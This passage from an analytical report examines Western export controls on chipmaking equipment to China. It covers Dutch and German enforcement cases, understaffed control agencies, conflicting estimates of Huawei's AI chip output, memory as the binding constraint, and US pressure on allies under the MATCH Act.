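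The judges called sharing technology with Russia extremely serious because it could strengthen the country's military and affect Ukraine (AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025)). Prosecutors could charge a broad sanctions offence because the EU forbids a wide range of technical help to Russia. The EU has no such ban for China, so if the same files had gone to Shanghai, prosecutors would have had to prove that the files contained technology on a control list, or rely on the laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets.

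Germany has used its export law against suspected Chinese agents. In April 2024, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of three people whom they accused, among other things, of sending a special laser to China without the licence EU rules required. No public information links that laser to chipmaking, but prosecutors would use the same law against someone who shipped an amplifier from Trumpf's EUV laser without a licence.

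Former ASML employees helped build the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, and they may have needed few documents to do so. Unlike copying files, working from memory leaves no trace on a server. Neither the Netherlands nor Germany restricts its citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs as broadly as the United States does. Both governments can act if someone hands over listed technology, but they would find it very difficult to prove what an engineer said in a laboratory in Shenzhen.

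### Agencies with too much to do

BIS, Dutch Customs and BAFA all have many tasks besides controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. BAFA also pays out energy subsidies, and most of the goods that Dutch Customs checks have nothing to do with export controls. In 2024, BIS had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees for controls on everything from night-vision goggles to AI processors. It is therefore hard to tell from the agencies' total staff numbers how many people can assess a scanner's overlay or recognise a laser module in a box of spare parts.

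The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had what CSIS describes as "massive staff departures", including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies. BIS has also restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. The House committee asks Congress to give BIS more lawyers and investigators, better computer systems and easier hiring. It also proposes lending American expertise to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

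The German government blamed unfilled posts for its slow licensing in 2023. The Dutch have an easier task with complete scanners, because they receive few applications and nearly all come from one company. Spare parts, second-hand machines and the many small suppliers are harder to watch. No EU agency could take over when a national one falls behind.

### How many AI chips can China make?

If the controls work, their effect should be visible in China's output of advanced chips, but analysts disagree even about how many wafers SMIC can process. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that SMIC's advanced capacity had grown only a little since 2020. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI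 chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* attributes the growth partly to delays by Japan and the Netherlands in adopting American controls.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of finished AI processors differ by a factor of four. The US government expected the company to make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. The Wire China gives an estimate of more than 700,000 for the Ascend 910C model.

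The low and high figures partly count different things. The American figure covers chips made in China. SemiAnalysis counts processors that Huawei ships, many of which contained dies (the bare pieces of silicon) made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei obtained 2.9 million of these dies by getting around export controls. Each 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for about 1.45 million processors. This was a serious enforcement failure, but it happened at a chipmaker in Taiwan, and stricter Dutch rules for SMIC would not have prevented it.

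SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months and thought SMIC could then take over. It claims that 20,000 wafers would be enough for millions of dies a month. That looks too high, because only about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, which makes 1.6 million a month before defects. At the yield of about 40% that industry insiders report, SMIC would get 640,000 good dies, enough for 320,000 processors a month or 3.8 million a year. That is still several times any estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, so if the capacity estimate is roughly right, something other than SMIC's scanners is limiting Huawei's production.

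Memory is probably the main limit on Huawei's output of AI processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside it that supply data very quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls HBM the binding constraint on Huawei. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. The House committee cites a similar forecast, in which output of Huawei's 910C processor falls from 800,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remains scarce.

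The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates Huawei's computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, using assumptions that favour Huawei. The analysts thus disagree widely about how many chips China makes, but much less about how far behind it is. American companies were due to deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even 805,000 Ascend chips would be under 6% of that total, and each is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips.

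Both estimates leave out Huawei's Chinese rivals. Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 AI processors in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, though Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warns that low yields at SMIC and a shortage of HBM could prevent this. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

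China's chip output is still growing in absolute terms. In September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of its next processor from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's current Ascend chips in one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Bloomberg Economics, in a comment carried by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society, said China had made real progress in working around the controls but was still stuck at 7 nm.

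The Council on Foreign Relations attributes that 7 nm limit to American and allied equipment controls. The claim is convincing for EUV scanners, because SMIC ordered one and never received it. The effect of the later restrictions on immersion scanners is much harder to judge, because SMIC had already bought many of them and nobody can observe how it would have grown without the restrictions. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

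If memory is the main limit on China's production of AI processors, one more scanner for SMIC will not add many processors at present. A scanner or an ASM deposition machine for CXMT, which is trying to make HBM, could add more. Dutch officials therefore have reason to scrutinize memory makers at least as closely as SMIC. This may not hold for long, because Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030. SMIC's machines would then matter more again, and any it buys now will still be running.

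### Controls that allies choose and controls they are forced to accept

McGuire argues that American controls on foreign-made goods have worked. He would suspend the allies' exemption until their rules fully match American ones. This would probably work on ASML itself, which needs Cymer's lasers, has large American customers and could not hide the sale of a scanner.

ASML applies for American licences where it has to. In 2023 and 2024, it sought licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of these applications at the time of the House committee's review. The committee sees the applications as proof that ASML was trying hard to keep the machines of Huawei's partners running. ASML could send most items from the Netherlands without asking BIS, so American inaction did not necessarily leave those fabs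 without parts.

A small dealer in used machines with no American business has less to fear from BIS, and BIS is less likely to hear about it. The customs service and police of the country where the dealer works are best placed to notice it. If their government has agreed to the control, they have a reason to look and to tell the US government what they find.

Without that help, BIS has to get its information elsewhere. The committee wants to pay whistleblowers, including people in China, and to require toolmakers to report exports directly to BIS. American secrecy can also hamper cooperation. For example, American officials did not publish their evidence for the EUV allegation of June 2026.

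The American penalties also suit minor offences poorly. Cutting ASML off from Cymer would stop deliveries to TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well, so Washington could credibly threaten it only over a serious breach. Fines are more practical, but BIS would first have to prove the breach with records that are mostly in Europe. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only the bare minimum where the MATCH Act is vague, for example on laser suppliers.

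American pressure can also become less effective over time as companies respond to it. Germann and colleagues found that Merck and SÜSS MicroTec both set out to rely less on American suppliers. Each American supplier a company replaces makes it a little harder for Washington to claim authority over the product. ASML cannot easily replace Cymer, but many makers of smaller tools and parts have more choice of suppliers.

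Controls agreed with allies also have weaknesses. They come late, as the NXT:1980i orders show, and a government may be reluctant to investigate its most valuable company. The existing arrangements are also secret. The committee wants the US secretary of state to assess how far the Netherlands and Japan comply with them, which suggests that Congress does not know. Yet the committee accepts that the controls would work best if the allies applied them directly.

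If allied governments refused to write the rules that the MATCH Act demands, BIS would have to police exports from their countries without their help, and with fewer experienced staff than it had when it negotiated the first controls.
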